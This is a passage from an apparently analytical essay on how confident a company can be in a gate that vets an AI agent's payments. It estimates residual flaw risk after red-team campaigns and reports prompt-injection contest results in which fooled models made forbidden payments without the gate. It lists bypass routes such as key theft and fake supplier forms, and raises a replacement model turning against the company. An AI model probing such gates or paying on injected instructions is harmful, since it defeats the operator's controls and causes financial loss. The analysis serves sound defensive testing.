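| The gate applies its rules correctly | A comparison fails on an unusual value | Prove or review the code |
| The gate and the bank read a request alike | One reads 5,000 as dollars, the other as cents | Send both the same odd requests and compare |
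| Nobody else can change the list or the policy | A thief steals a key or submits a fake supplier form | Attack the key storage and the form |

Many small payments to a dishonest supplier could also add up to a large loss without breaking either rule. Uchibeke acknowledges that the gate judged each request separately and so could miss this. The invoice company's claim doesn't cover it either, so the company needs a limit on daily totals or a separate argument.

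People will certainly search for flaws in a gate that protects money, so the next step is to estimate the risk. Suppose the reviewer puts the chance of a flaw at 0.01, and a competent campaign finds an existing flaw half the time. The first attacker then succeeds with probability 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005. If three independent campaigns fail, the chance of a flaw falls to

```
(0.01 × 0.5³) / (0.01 × 0.5³ + 0.99) ≈ 0.0013
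```

and the next attacker of equal ability succeeds with half that probability, about 0.0006.

| Failed campaigns | Chance of a flaw | Chance the next equal attacker succeeds | Chance of a flaw if campaigns share a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 0.50% | 1.00% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.25% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.13% | 0.50% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.06% | 0.50% |

The 0.06% is for a single attacker, and this gate will face many. Ten independent attackers of the same ability would find an existing flaw 99.9% of the time. The company should therefore compare its risk limit with the 0.13% chance that a flaw exists.

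A company should pay for a test campaign only if it costs less than the loss it is expected to prevent. Suppose a flaw would eventually cost the company $20 million, and engineers can repair any flaw the testers find. The first campaign has a 0.5% chance of finding one, so it is worth up to $100,000. If it finds nothing, a second is worth about $50,000, a third $25,000 and a fourth $13,000. If each campaign costs $20,000 and none finds a flaw, the company should stop after three.

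The last column of the table shows what happens if the campaigns are not independent. Suppose all these testers would find the same half of the flaws a gate might have and miss the rest. Each campaign still finds an existing flaw half the time. The first failure rules out the kinds they can find, which lowers the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, and the other two failures add no information. An attacker with different skills, who finds the remaining kinds 90% of the time, would succeed with probability 0.45%, about seven times the 0.06% the company thought it had reached. After the first failure, a second campaign by similar testers is worth nothing, but one by people with the attacker's skills is worth about $90,000.

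A stronger attacker affects the estimate less if the campaigns really were independent. An attacker who finds 90% of flaws would succeed with probability 0.11%, and no attacker's chance of success can exceed 0.13%, the probability that a flaw exists.

The contest had a blind spot at its hardest level, where 879 attempts failed and a $5,000 prize went unclaimed. The policy at that level allowed no payments, so a gate that refused everything would also have passed. The replay was a better test because it included levels at which some payments were allowed. At those levels, models without the gate made 140 forbidden payments in 76,842 runs. With the gate, they made none in 69,297 runs, and permitted payments went through in 25,370 of those runs.

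This is good evidence that the gate stops a fooled model from paying a stranger, but much weaker evidence about flaws in the gate itself. In all those runs, the gate refused only 148 requests because of a forbidden recipient, and checking a name against a list is the part a reviewer could most easily verify by reading the code. Uchibeke notes that the contestants tended to use social engineering rather than attack the protocol, and could not see the policy. If the gate had a 1% chance of containing a flaw, and a contest like this had a 5% chance of exposing it, finding nothing would lower the chance of a flaw only to 0.95%.

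The replay also used a local copy of the gate, which agreed with the hosted version on all 100 cases compared but enforced an extra rule at one level. Uchibeke therefore warns that the zero at that level is not by itself evidence about the published policy.

The invoice company should run the attack test, but on targets other than the model. One campaign could look for payment routes that avoid the gate, another could examine how the gate and the bank interpret requests, and a third could attack the keys and the supplier form. Because each campaign needs different skills, they are less likely to all miss the same weakness.

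### When to reopen the decision

If the campaigns find nothing and the company stops testing, it should write down what would make it start again. The clearest reason is a new way to make payments, such as a second banking tool or permission for the agent to delegate work to other agents. Another is a new version of the gate, of the software that calls it, or of the bank's interface, because new code may contain a new flaw. A change in settings is also a reason. For example, the Open Agent Passport blocks actions when the gate is unavailable, but operators can reverse this during development, and someone may forget to change it back.

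Other changes weaken the evidence without changing the system. If the argument includes a machine-checked proof and the checker turns out to have a soundness bug, the company has to recheck the proof. A new attack technique makes old null results less valuable. Raising the payment limit from $5,000 to $500,000 makes the same chance of a flaw less acceptable. Setting a date for the next review helps catch changes that nobody noticed.

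Replacing the language model is a less obvious case. The claim about the gate covers any model, so a new one doesn't undermine the argument. But if the new model is much better at finding software flaws, and might turn against the company or obey someone who has, it is a stronger potential attacker right next to the gate. The company should then repeat the campaigns with attackers at least as capable as the new model.
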